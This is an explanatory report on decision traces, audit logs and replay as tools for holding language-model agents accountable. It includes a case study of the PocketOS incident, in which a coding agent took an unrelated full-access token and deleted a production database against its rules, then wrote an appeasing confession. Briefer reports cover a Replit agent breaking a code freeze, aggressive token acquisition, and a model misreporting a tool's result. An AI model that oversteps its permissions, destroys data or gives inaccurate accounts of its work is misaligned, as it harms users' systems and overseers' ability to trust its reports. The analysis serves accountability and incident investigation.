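# Decision traces as a substitute for explaining a language model's internals in high-stakes use

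## What a decision trace contains and what it is meant to replace

A decision trace is the ordered record that software keeps while an AI system works through a task. It lists the instructions the system received, the data it looked up, the actions it took, the rules that applied, the approvals people gave and the reasons the system wrote down. Banks, hospitals and software companies now use systems built on language models for consequential work, but nobody can yet fully explain how such a model arrives at a particular output. Some engineers and compliance specialists propose using traces, instead of explanations of the model's internals, to hold these systems accountable.

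A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one short piece at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which an automatic training process sets. To produce each new piece of text, the computer combines the weights with the text so far and calculates many intermediate numbers, called activations. The weights and activations together make up the model's internals.

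A language model on its own only produces text, but software can turn it into an agent by running it in a loop. The model writes a request for an operation, such as a database query or a refund. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes its next request. Each request is a tool call, and one execution of the loop, from the first instruction to the last action, is a run. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) represents a run as a sequence τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …), where s is the agent's state at each step, a is the action it takes and o is the observation that comes back. A trace can hold the actions and observations in full, but it holds only the parts of the state that exist as text or data outside the network.

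### One bank transfer, line by line

In an invented case, a bank's monitoring software flags a transfer of €48,000 from a furniture importer to a supplier it has never paid before. An agent has to release the payment, hold it or pass it to an investigator. The importer's limit for a single transfer is €25,000.

| Line | Content of the trace | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instruction: triage this alert; release nothing above the customer's limit without a compliance officer's approval | A person at the bank; the software added the time and the model version |
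| 2 | Sanctions lookup on the supplier's name; result: no match | The model wrote the query, a tool wrote the result |
| 3 | Customer profile: six years with the bank, a purchase of about €50,000 planned for spring, a remark that the client hates delays | A tool returned it; bank staff wrote the remark |
| 4 | Proposed release; limit check failed, €48,000 against €25,000 | The model made the proposal, the software ran the check |
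| 5 | Approval by a named compliance officer, 17 minutes later | A person; the software recorded the login and the time |
| 6 | Payment released; confirmation from the payment network | An outside system |
| 7 | Stated rationale: "Released because the payee is not on a sanctions list and the amount matches a planned purchase" | The model |

The limit check is about as reliable as a line in the trace can be, because fixed code compared two numbers. A constraint, meaning a rule on what the system may do, can take two forms. The limit appears in line 1 as a sentence that the model may or may not follow, and in line 4 as a check, a test that the software applies to a proposed action before carrying it out.

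Other lines in the trace need more care. "No match" is reliable only for the name the model searched for, so if the model dropped half of the company's name, the result is true but useless. The approval proves that somebody used the officer's login, but not that the officer read the file. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, raises this concern about government offices, where reviewers tend to defer to a machine's recommendation, and suggests looking for officials who approve files faster than anyone could read them.

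The only evidence for the stated rationale is the model's own output. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, sort the links in a trace by whether the surrounding software logged them, somebody inferred them afterwards, or the agent declared them. They rate declared links the weakest. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, borrow a similar ranking from auditors. From weakest to strongest, it runs from the agent's own reasoning through internal logs to confirmation by an exchange or a broker. They fill in a complete record for one fictional share order, and the rationale is the only field that rests on the agent's word. Outside records can also reveal discrepancies that the agent's own account would not. In the same example, the agent's books list 3,000 shares, but the broker's statement lists 2,800.

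### Five questions for an investigator

If the supplier turns out to be a fraud, an investigator who opens the file a month later may ask what happened, whether the bank's rules permitted it, who authorised it, whether the evidence supported it, and what caused the model to propose a release. In ordinary speech, people use "why" for most of these questions, but a trace helps answer some of them much more than others.

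Auditors need a complete record to establish what happened. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that notes a database call but omits the query and the data returned, so an auditor can see that the call happened but can't reconstruct it. Missing steps do more harm than missing details. In another of the paper's examples, an agent sends an email with human approval, but the record omits that a policy check had blocked an earlier email and that the agent had changed the content and tried again. The bank's trace could also be missing a step. If the agent had first tried to split the payment into two transfers of €24,000, and the software had blocked the attempt without logging it, the remaining entries would look like a routine referral.

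Whether a record can show that an action was permitted depends on which fields it contains. Nian and colleagues treat a rule as a test on the record with three possible results: comply, violate or undecidable. They prove that if a field the rule needs is absent from every step that bears on the rule, the result is undecidable, however many other events the log contains. The rule in line 1 needs the amount, the limit, the approver's role, and the times of approval and release. Without the times, nobody can tell whether the approval came before the money was released.

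Besides the officer in line 5, other people exercised authority when they set the limit, chose the model version and gave the agent the power to release payments. For this reason, *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) calls for a record that starts before the run. The paper's audit trail is a chronological, tamper-evident ledger that links technical events, such as deployments, to the approvals and waivers behind them.

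The investigator has to read the evidence and judge whether it supported the release. Here it looks weak, because a sanctions list covers only sanctioned parties and nobody checked that the supplier was a real company. The trace makes this criticism possible, and it would be valid whatever happened inside the model.

Nian and colleagues distinguish between accountability, auditability and auditing, which people often use as synonyms. Accountability is the goal, meaning that an auditor can determine whether the system complied and assign responsibility if it did not. In ordinary use the word also implies consequences, such as the bank repaying the customer. A system is auditable if it produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to reach those conclusions, and auditing is the work of reconstructing and judging what happened. Their list of auditors' questions covers the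 action, its context, compliance, responsibility and the integrity of the evidence, but not what caused the model's choice. They write that the relevant unit is "not every latent model state".

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), a study of software that matches patients to clinical trials, uses a stricter definition, under which a decision is accountable only if the conditions it depended on have a testable link to the outcome. Its system, VERDICT, uses the language model only to translate patient records into explicit statements, and formal methods derive the decision from them. The translation can still be wrong, but a reviewer can read every later step. Under this definition, the bank's trace is insufficient even with every field filled in, so some of the disagreement about traces is about what accountability requires.

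### Influence and justification

Line 3 contains two facts that could have influenced the model. The planned purchase is a reason to release the payment because it would explain the unusual amount. The remark that the client hates delays is not evidence that the payment is legitimate, but it is in the same block of text and may have led the model to propose the release. The sanctions result partly justifies a release, but the model might have proposed one without it.

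Wang and colleagues' scheme for describing runs separates what influenced a decision from what justifies it. They point out that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it, and that a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action but give no support for it. A reader can judge whether a document supports a conclusion by comparing the two texts, but finding out whether a step depended on the document usually requires removing it and running the step again, or tracking the flow of information through the system. The log alone shows only that the document was among the inputs.

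Diagrams drawn from traces can mix records with interpretation. In *LEDGER*, Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) built a tool that turns the log of a coding or data-analysis session into a graph, with separate arrows for evidence that "informs" a later step and evidence that "supports" a claim. Ordinary code extracts the records, but a language model reads them and draws the arrows, so Kim and colleagues tell reviewers to treat the records as evidence and the graph as interpretation. A "supports" arrow from the customer profile to the release would be a second model's interpretation of the first model's work.

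### The argument from human record-keeping

*The Agent That Can't Explain Itself Won't Survive the First Audit* (postsyntax, 2026), a practitioners' newsletter, advocates relying on traces. It calls the question of how a model computes "mostly irrelevant to an enterprise audit", because auditors ask who authorised an action. TechTarget's *AI decision trails are the new audit trail* asks firms to record what evidence was available, how the AI used it, what the human reviewer was shown, what the reviewer accepted or questioned, and who owned the final decision.

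*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) concludes that explaining how certain factors affected an AI system's decision does not require following the flow of bits through the system, just as explaining a person's decision does not require following signals through their neurons. The paper, by a working group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, surveys when American law makes people explain themselves. A judge must give reasons for a criminal sentence so that the defendant can challenge them. Nobody can compel a jury to say why it believed a witness, and a manufacturer whose badly designed product injures someone owes damages whatever its reasons were. Where the law does require an explanation, the explanation has to show how certain factors affected the outcome.

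For Doshi-Velez and colleagues, an adequate explanation answers at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases came out differently. They thought outsiders could answer these causal questions without examining the system's internals. For example, to test whether race affected a loan refusal, an outsider can submit the same application with only the race changed. This method assumes that the system behaves reproducibly, which was a fair assumption for much of the software of 2017 but is doubtful for language-model agents. They also saw that the method needs preparation. A doctor can often reconstruct the reasons for a diagnosis after a lawsuit is filed, but software can do this only if its designers arranged to store the inputs and intermediate steps.

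Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, review evidence that much human decision-making is opaque too, and suspect critics of holding machines to a standard that no official meets. A judge can say how much weight each factor carried in a sentencing decision, which is useful but does not reveal the process that produced the weights. Zerilli and colleagues draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which explains behaviour by beliefs and aims rather than by mechanism. People justify their actions to one another at that level, and Zerilli and colleagues think automated decisions should be explained at that level too.

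Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* rejects this argument, which it reduces to two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and the second is that, if so, it is a mistake to demand that AI be more transparent. The second premise looks weaker if human opacity is a misfortune rather than a benchmark, and Caputo gives reasons to see it that way. When an examiner refuses a disability claim, nobody can verify that the stated reasons match the thinking behind the refusal, and even the examiner may not know. The law therefore requires written records, which provide accountability for "what experts say they did", and experienced officials learn to write files that survive review. On this account, the law settled for records as a second best because nobody can look inside a brain to check its reasoning. A neural network can be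 inspected in ways that a brain cannot, although Caputo grants that current techniques give limited insight into large models.

Some philosophers add that giving reasons changes the person who gives them. An official who has cited a rule in public has a motive to follow it next time, but a rationale generated after the fact puts no such pressure on a model. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli argues that explanations in terms of reasons will often be enough to judge whether a decision was justified, and then discusses the cases that need something deeper.

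Chaduvula and colleagues had a language model grade complete traces from two sets of agent tasks against a list of possible faults, without telling it which runs had succeeded. Inconsistent tracking of the task's state was 2.7 times as common in failed runs. Standard methods that score the influence of each input feature could identify kinds of behaviour associated with failure across many runs, but could not reliably locate the broken rule in a particular run. This is good evidence that traces help diagnose failures. The researchers deliberately left out methods that examine a model's internals, so how traces compare with those methods remains open.

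### The computation outside the record

The main objection to decision traces is that they don't show what caused the model's output. Between lines 3 and 4 of the bank's trace, the network turned a few pages of text into a proposal to release €48,000. The trace does not contain the activations that carried out that computation. The model wrote line 7, which reads like a report of the computation, the same way it wrote its other lines, by continuing the text in front of it. Wang and colleagues describe a reasoning trace as something the model emitted, not an observation of the computation. The same is true of a chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that many models write before they answer. It may well shape the answer, but in experiments it has left out things that influenced the answer.

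Researchers call a stated rationale faithful if it correctly reports the factors that caused the output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing the rationale is to people. They use the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since the judge will act on it. Researchers cannot directly observe whether a rationale is faithful. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that they have to use indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions across tasks and models.

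This matters only modestly in the transfer case, because the release was poorly supported whatever caused it. But the same agent might tend to hold payments from customers with foreign-sounding names and explain each hold by the size of the payment. Every action could be logged accurately, every hold permissible and every rationale sensible, and the bank would still be discriminating. Doshi-Velez and colleagues observe that some discrimination shows up only in aggregate, so a few thousand traces might expose a pattern that no single trace could.

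Interpretability is the direct way to look for the cause of a model's output. Its methods examine the model's internals, for example to find the parts of the network that produce a given behaviour. They generally need the model's weights, which a bank that rents its model from a vendor will not usually have.

The indirect way is to run the case again, usually called "replay", a word that covers three procedures of very different value. Playback reconstructs the recorded run from stored responses without calling the model, so an investigator can step through the case but cannot see what the model would have done otherwise. A re-run calls the model again on the same task, under stated conditions, and compares the new record with the old one to test whether the decision was stable. In a counterfactual re-run, the investigator changes one thing, such as deleting the remark that the client hates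 delays, and checks whether the outcome changes.

Since a model's output can vary between identical runs, the investigator would need many runs with the remark and many without it. If the agent proposes a release in 90 of 100 runs with the remark and in 40 of 100 without it, the remark clearly affects what this model proposes in this sort of case. It is still uncertain whether the remark changed the outcome of the original run, which might have ended in a release anyway.

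## The PocketOS database deletion and the agent's own account of it

In April 2026 an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software car-rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and customer records. When the founder, Jer Crane, asked the agent why, it produced a contrite statement that Crane called a confession. He published the statement with the command that deleted the data, so outsiders can compare the agent's stated reasons with part of the trace.

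The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a cloud provider. Most of the public facts come from Crane's long post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway has since confirmed several of them and corrected others. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reported that ABC News had asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reported that its writer had seen no statement from either company.

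The deletion happened on Friday 24 April 2026, though reports disagree about the date. Crane wrote of "one Friday afternoon" and called 23 April "the day before our incident". AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* (2026) and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* also give the 24th. Leib implies Saturday. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but that date was a Saturday. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* appears under 27 April. Crane posted on the Saturday and wrote "yesterday", which probably explains some of the confusion.

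### From a staging task to a deleted volume

According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the software where developers test changes without affecting customers. It ran into a credential mismatch, a problem with login details that Crane does not describe further. It then looked for an API token, a string of characters that lets a program send commands to an online service, and found one in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains.

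*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Railway engineer Abdelwahab, confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine and that the token gave access to the whole account. Crane says that every Railway token had full powers and that nothing warned him. Abdelwahab replies that customers could also create tokens limited to one workspace or project, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Those limits restrict where a token works but not which operations it allows, so Crane's complaint about a domain-management token that could delete data still has merit.

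Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" had been "granted" a token with full permissions, as Leib reports. When people on social media blamed Crane for giving the agent too much access, he replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it", according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*. Both descriptions fit the facts, since PocketOS left the token where the agent could read it, but nobody told the agent to use it.

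The deletion took a single web request containing the token, the ID of a volume (a unit of disk storage) and the name of an operation, volumeDelete. Crane says it took nine seconds, and Railway's software asked for no confirmation. Abdelwahab agrees that the API ran such requests immediately, with no way to undo them, although Railway's dashboard would have delayed the same deletion by 48 hours. Another customer, antjanlaban (2026), had already reported in *Postgress volume lost* on 13 April that they had deleted the wrong production volume with the same operation, and mentioned no AI agent. A Railway employee answered that the operation performs an "immediate, permanent deletion without a grace period".

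Crane found that the backups were gone too, because Railway kept them on the volume they were meant to protect. The newest copy he could find was three months old. PocketOS restored it and spent the Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. By 27 April, Railway had recovered the recent data. Abdelwahab explains that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had only made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard.

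Cooper told ABC News that the restoration took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact. A Railway spokeswoman said much of the earlier delay happened because a support engineer thought somebody was already working on the ticket (Chandler, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*).

### How the agent came to confess

The confession opens by quoting a rule never to guess, in capitals and with an expletive, and continues "and that's exactly what I did". The agent wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging, without checking or reading Railway's documentation. It quoted a second rule, against destructive commands that the user has not requested. It said it had deleted the volume to "fix" the credential mismatch when it should have asked first, and ended with a list of failings under the words "I violated every principle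 I was given".

The model wrote the confession by continuing a conversation that ended with Crane's question. That conversation would also have included the rules, the commands and whatever Crane had written about the damage. When someone asks an agent why it did such a thing, a very likely continuation is an apology that accepts blame and cites the broken rules. Live Science points to studies in which AI agents flatter and appease their users. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* asks how anyone who had just watched a chatbot make a major mistake could expect it "to accurately apportion fault".

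Agents have written similar apologies after other accidents. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes how the newer Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one. The Russian headline quotes the model as saying that the database was destroyed and that it was to blame. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports an apology from a Claude Code agent that had deleted 48,000 files.

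Another model or a person could have written most of the PocketOS confession without knowing what went on in the network, by reading the transcript and listing the broken rules. The exception is the sentence about assuming that the deletion would affect only staging, which makes a claim about what the model believed when it made the call. That claim could be accurate, because the model has access to activations computed from the earlier text when it answers. But asking the model, as Crane did, gives no way to tell an accurate report from a plausible guess.

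### Which claims the record can settle

Crane's post contains the final command and the confession, but not the earlier tool calls, their results or anything the agent wrote while it was working. The post is therefore enough to settle some claims. The full log would settle others if Crane released it, but a few would remain unsettled even then.

| Claim | Who makes it | What bears on it | Status |
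|---|---|---|---|
| The token could delete production data | Crane | Railway's permission settings | Confirmed by Railway |
| The deletion ran without a confirmation step | Crane | Railway's software | Confirmed by Railway |
| Nobody asked the agent to delete anything | The agent, Crane, Railway | The conversation before the call | Undisputed; the full log would settle it |
| The agent did not read Railway's documentation | The agent | The list of files and pages it opened | The full log would settle it |
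| Three months of data were gone | Crane | The later recovery | Refuted |
| The agent violated every principle it was given | The agent | The wording of the rules | Doubtful |
| The agent assumed the volume belonged only to staging | The agent | No direct record | Out of reach |
| The agent deleted the volume to fix the mismatch | The agent, Crane, Railway | No direct record | Out of reach |

The confession's claim about violated principles is open to doubt, although it looks like the safest claim there and most news reports repeated it. The second rule, as the agent quoted it, forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands" and gives two examples. The request to Railway was not a command to git, which is a program that tracks versions of code. The agent still counted the deletion as a violation, arguing that deleting a volume is "far worse than a force push", one of the two examples. Whoever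 wrote the rule would surely have wanted it to cover a production database, but read literally it didn't. The rule against guessing does apply, but whether the agent guessed depends on what it had looked up beforehand.

Even the full log could only make the agent's claimed assumption about staging more or less believable. The agent must have got the volume's ID from somewhere. If the result that supplied the ID also labelled the volume as production, the agent's account would look invented. The account would be plausible, though still unproven, if the volume had no label or was labelled as staging.

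According to Crane's narrative, Railway's blog post and the confession, the agent deleted the volume to solve its login problem. But these sources may not be independent. Railway presumably learned the motive from Crane, and Crane may have learned it from the confession, which, like his narrative, puts scare quotes around "fix". He may instead have read it in something the agent wrote during the run, which would be somewhat better evidence because no one had yet accused the agent of anything.

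People's accounts need checking against the record too. Crane quotes a reply from Cooper on X ("That 1000% shouldn't be possible") but complains later in the same post that Cooper had not responded publicly.

### Remedies that need no access to the weights

Crane's main demands were tokens that customers can restrict by operation and environment, a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself, and backups stored separately from the original data. Each follows from the record, which shows that the token worked on a volume that had nothing to do with domains, the request went through unchallenged, and the backups Crane relied on disappeared with the volume. An engineer could have made the same list without knowing that a language model was involved. The first two measures could also have saved antjanlaban's database.

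Railway made the same kind of repair. Abdelwahab says the company now delays deletions through the API by 48 hours, also delays the deletion of backups, and will reconsider how it presents the choice of tokens. The delays give customers time to undo a deletion but do not require a person to approve it. Chandler describes a similar loss reported in March 2026 by the developer Alexey Grigorev, in which a Claude Code agent deleted the production database of his course platform. Grigorev added backups, daily restore tests and deletion protection, but did not change anything about the agent.

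The incident is also good evidence against relying on written instructions alone. Crane's project configuration and Cursor both had safety rules, and Crane concluded that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing". Kip Boyle makes the same point in SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026): "A prompt asks; architecture enforces." A check before execution would have applied to the request regardless of how the model interpreted its instructions.

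These measures block a known route to the damage. They protect less against an agent that responds to an obstacle by searching the disk for somebody else's credentials, because next time it may find a token for a different service that has no 48-hour delay. To judge that risk, PocketOS would need to know how often the model behaves like this and what triggers it.

### The missing cause

Before the incident, Anthropic had published some evidence of how the model behaves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report released with Claude Opus 4.6 in February, describes the model as "at times overly agentic" in coding work, "taking risky actions without first seeking user permission". A separate Anthropic report on sabotage risks, quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, mentions "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens"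 during internal trials. The PocketOS run closely fits both descriptions. The reports make the agent's conduct less surprising, and they should have worried anyone who kept a powerful token on the same disk, but a tendency across many runs does not identify what led the agent to delete the database in this one.

Several explanations remain possible. The model may have applied the rule only to git, as its wording allows. It may have taken the volume for disposable test data. The rules may have had little influence that late in a long conversation, or training may have rewarded finishing the task so strongly that the rules hardly mattered. The first explanation calls for a better-worded rule, the second for clearer labels on volumes, and the last for changes that only Anthropic can make. Counterfactual re-runs could help distinguish some of these explanations, for instance by rewording the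 rule and counting how often the agent still deletes the volume.

An earlier accident makes the wording of the rule look like less of an excuse. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reported that a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database in July 2025 during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the system. A freeze covers every kind of change, so the deletion broke it on any reading. The agent evidently still had access, so it could break the freeze, just as the PocketOS agent could break its rules. It also apologised for "a catastrophic failure on my part", but the apology leaves the cause as unclear as the PocketOS confession does.

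Railway's part of the failure is much easier to explain. In an earlier post, Abdelwahab had published some of the company's deletion code, which removes a volume immediately unless the request asks for a delay and supplies certain details. An engineer can read that code and see why a given request was or wasn't delayed. The model has no such code to read, but its developer can sometimes explain more of its behavior by examining its internals.

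Anthropic's report describes a test of the same model in which a tool returned 492 as the answer to a maths problem whose correct answer was 491. The model told the user that the tool had returned 491. The log was enough to show that this was false. The researchers first found patterns in the model's activations associated with deception, so they traced which internal signals had produced the answer. They found that the model had already worked out 491 itself and that this result had competed with the tool's output. They considered this a more benign explanation than an intent to deceive. Crane could not have run that analysis on his agent because he did not have the weights.

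## Replaying financial agents and comparing the records

An investigator without access to a model's weights can still play back a stored run or re-run the case. Playback tests the record and the software around the model, while re-running tests whether the agent would behave the same way again. Two 2026 studies of financial agents found that an agent often reaches the same decision by different steps, and that comparing runs can miss an error they all share.

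### Playback from stored responses

*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, open-source software that records every step of a run in a log that it only adds to. When the agent calls the model, ActiveGraph computes a hash of the whole request, including the instructions, messages, model name, tool definitions and required output format. The hash is a short string that changes if any part of the request changes. ActiveGraph saves the model's response under this hash, and each tool result under the tool's name and a hash of its inputs. During playback, the code around the model runs again, and any model request whose hash matches a stored one gets the stored response instead of a new model call.

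In the invented case of the €48,000 transfer, playback would rerun the limit check on the same two numbers but take the model's proposal to release the payment from storage. Playback is also safe for tools that change the outside world. With such a log, an engineer at PocketOS could have stepped through the whole run without deleting anything again.

ActiveGraph has two playback modes. In permissive mode, the default, it copies events from the log and serves stored responses wherever the hashes match. If a developer has edited a prompt since the run, the hash no longer matches, so ActiveGraph calls the model again and logs the answer in a new run. In strict mode, it reruns the code, compares each event with the recorded one and stops with an error at the first difference. Code that reads the computer's clock, for instance, passes in permissive mode and fails in strict mode. An auditor who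 wants to examine the original run needs strict mode, because permissive mode may include answers the model generated during playback.

An error-free strict replay shows only that the ordinary code is reproducible. Nakajima calls such a replay "a proof that the run is reproducible", but concedes elsewhere in the paper that determinism here is "never a claim that running the agent is reproducible". The paper's main example, an agent that researches three companies for an investor, logs 671 events, including 103 model calls. Two executions give identical logs, but both use stored responses throughout.

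Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, present a similar tool. Developers mark each point where the agent calls a model, calls a tool or chooses its next step, and Chronicle stores the inputs and outputs. Chawla and Koul acknowledge that if a developer forgets to mark a call whose result can vary, that call runs live during playback and Chronicle does not detect this. Chronicle played back six recorded failures 20 times with no differences, but in all six, fixed code had taken the place of the model.

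Chronicle can also run some steps live with new code and take the rest from storage, which lets a team test a repair on a recorded incident. In one of the six failures, a customer asked to sell about $1,000 of stock, but the agent confused dollars with shares and sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. Chawla and Koul took the model's first response from storage and ran the order tool live with a new limit, and the tool blocked the sale. When they took every response from storage, the test returned the old sale regardless of the repair, because the tool never ran. Partly live replay suits remedies like Railway's, in which engineers change the software around the model and leave the model alone.

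Investigators also need to be able to find evidence in the log. In *Reliable Before Profitable*, Mao, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave a language model 44 records from an agent system that develops trading strategies and asked it to locate specific evidence. The model found all of the evidence when the files were sorted by stage and linked to one another, and 43% when the same files were unsorted and it was allowed the same number of lookups. The researchers could reconstruct the final decision in all 44 cases from the sorted files, but in none from the unsorted ones. Their reconstruction repeated the tests of each trading strategy but reused the reviewer's stored recommendation, so it does not show whether the reviewer would recommend the same thing again.

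### Why a re-run can differ at temperature zero

Replaying a decision means calling the model again. A model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each position, it gives every possible token a score, and the software picks one at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be picked. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score, so the same request should produce the same text every time.

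Rerunning a language model on the same input often doesn't reproduce its output. In September 2025, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reported that sending "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended partway through a sentence about where Feynman was born. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

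Rounding is part of the explanation. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A language model adds up long lists of numbers for each token, and when two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny difference in a total can change which one scores higher.

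Rounding would do no harm if the computer always added in the same order, but the order changes with the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. To save time, the server splits up its sums differently for large and small batches, so a customer's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Many engineers thought the order depended on which parallel processor finished first, but Thinking Machines Lab found that this is not the cause. It repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got exactly the same result each time.

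The researchers then replaced the standard routines with ones that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 texts came out identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the best version of the new routines took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, express the problem in a formula that is useful for anyone deciding what to log. They write a model's output as

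y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B)

where x is the prompt, s is the seed that fixes the random choices, M is the model, D is the hardware and software, T is a set of values that fixes how the sums are done, and B is the state of the server, including the other requests in the batch. A firm that runs its own server can record everything up to T fairly easily. B changes from moment to moment. Reproducible inference means that y stays the same whatever B is, so nobody needs to record it.

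Engineers have made much progress towards exact re-runs since 2025. SGLang and vLLM, two programs that many companies use to run models, both have a reproducible mode. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported that SGLang's mode was 34% slower on average and recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes its version as a beta. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, September 2026) tested both programs by comparing the scores for the next token bit by bit. vLLM's reproducible mode passed every comparison on a Llama model, but on a Gemma model both programs' reproducible modes failed some comparisons in every type of test. A different score does not always lead to a different word, but given these failures, a bank could not promise an auditor an exact re-run.

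Qin and colleagues also built their own program, which passed all 5,488 comparisons and comes with a computer-checked proof, but it is slower than the ordinary modes. Speed became much less of an obstacle in November 2026, when Xin and colleagues achieved reproducible output on two models, one with 70 billion weights, at 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token. Other groups avoid writing new routines. *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the size and layout of the batch, while *CoRun* (2026) uses padding and scheduling. Without such measures, a change in server load alone can change a model's answers, as Xin and colleagues found on 33 of 1,319 school maths problems (about one in 40) with SGLang in its normal mode.

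These methods help only those who control the server, so a bank that rents a model from a vendor has far fewer options. Anthropic tells programmers that results "will not be fully deterministic" even at temperature zero. According to OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports the temperature setting and silently ignores it. Cohere lets customers set a seed so that repeated requests return the same tokens, but warns that model updates may invalidate the seed. Trace fields can also mislead. In ActiveGraph's example log, a request to Claude Sonnet 4.5 is labeled "deterministic" because its temperature is zero.

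Changing data also causes variation. If a tool looks up a customer's balance, a re-run next month may return a different balance, and the agent may reasonably make a different decision. An experimenter can reuse the tool's original responses, but then has to decide what to return when the agent makes a query it did not make the first time.

### Measuring agreement between runs

*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) proposes the Determinism-Faithfulness Assurance Harness (DFAH), a method for re-running financial agents and comparing the records. The word "faithfulness" in the name does not refer to whether a model gives its true reasons. The companion study, *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026), adds new re-runs, a test of incomplete records, and experiments with permission checks in a simulated bank. Khatchadourian works at IBM and is the only author of both papers.

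The agents in these studies do two kinds of routine work, with 50 invented cases of each. In the compliance task, the agent reviews an alert about a transaction and decides whether to dismiss, investigate or escalate it. In the data task, the agent handles an error in a financial record, such as a negative price, and decides whether to fix it automatically, quarantine the record or escalate the problem to a person. The tools are simulated and use fixed data.

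*DFAH-Bench* scores each case twice. Suppose the agent handles the same case N times. In run r it reaches decision d_r by path t_r, where the path is the ordered list of tools it called. Then

decision agreement = max over y of #{r : d_r = y} / N

path agreement = max over t of #{r : t_r = t} / N

In words, decision agreement is the share of runs that reached the most common decision, and path agreement is the share that followed the most common path. In one data case, Gemini 2.0 Flash produced these three runs:

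| Run | Tools called, in order | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Historical fixes, reference data, human escalation | Escalate |
| 2 | Reference data, historical fixes | Escalate |
| 3 | Historical fixes, reference data | Escalate |

All three decisions match, so decision agreement is 3/3, or 1. No two paths match, so path agreement is 1/3. The difference between runs 2 and 3 is probably harmless, since the agent made the same two lookups in a different order. The difference from run 1 could matter a great deal, because only run 1 includes a call to the tool that hands the case to a person. In a real bank, runs 2 and 3 could have left a case marked "escalate" that nobody had received, unless some other software acted on the label.

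Differences of this kind are fairly common in the older records of 4,157 runs that *DFAH-Bench* analyses. In 627 groups of repeated runs, the runs within each group all reached the same decision, but the path varied in 122 of those groups. The agents changed only the order of the tools in 17 groups, changed only the number of times they called a tool in 58, and called different tools in the other 47. In 36 of those 47, at least one of the differing tools controls or acts on a case rather than only looking something up.

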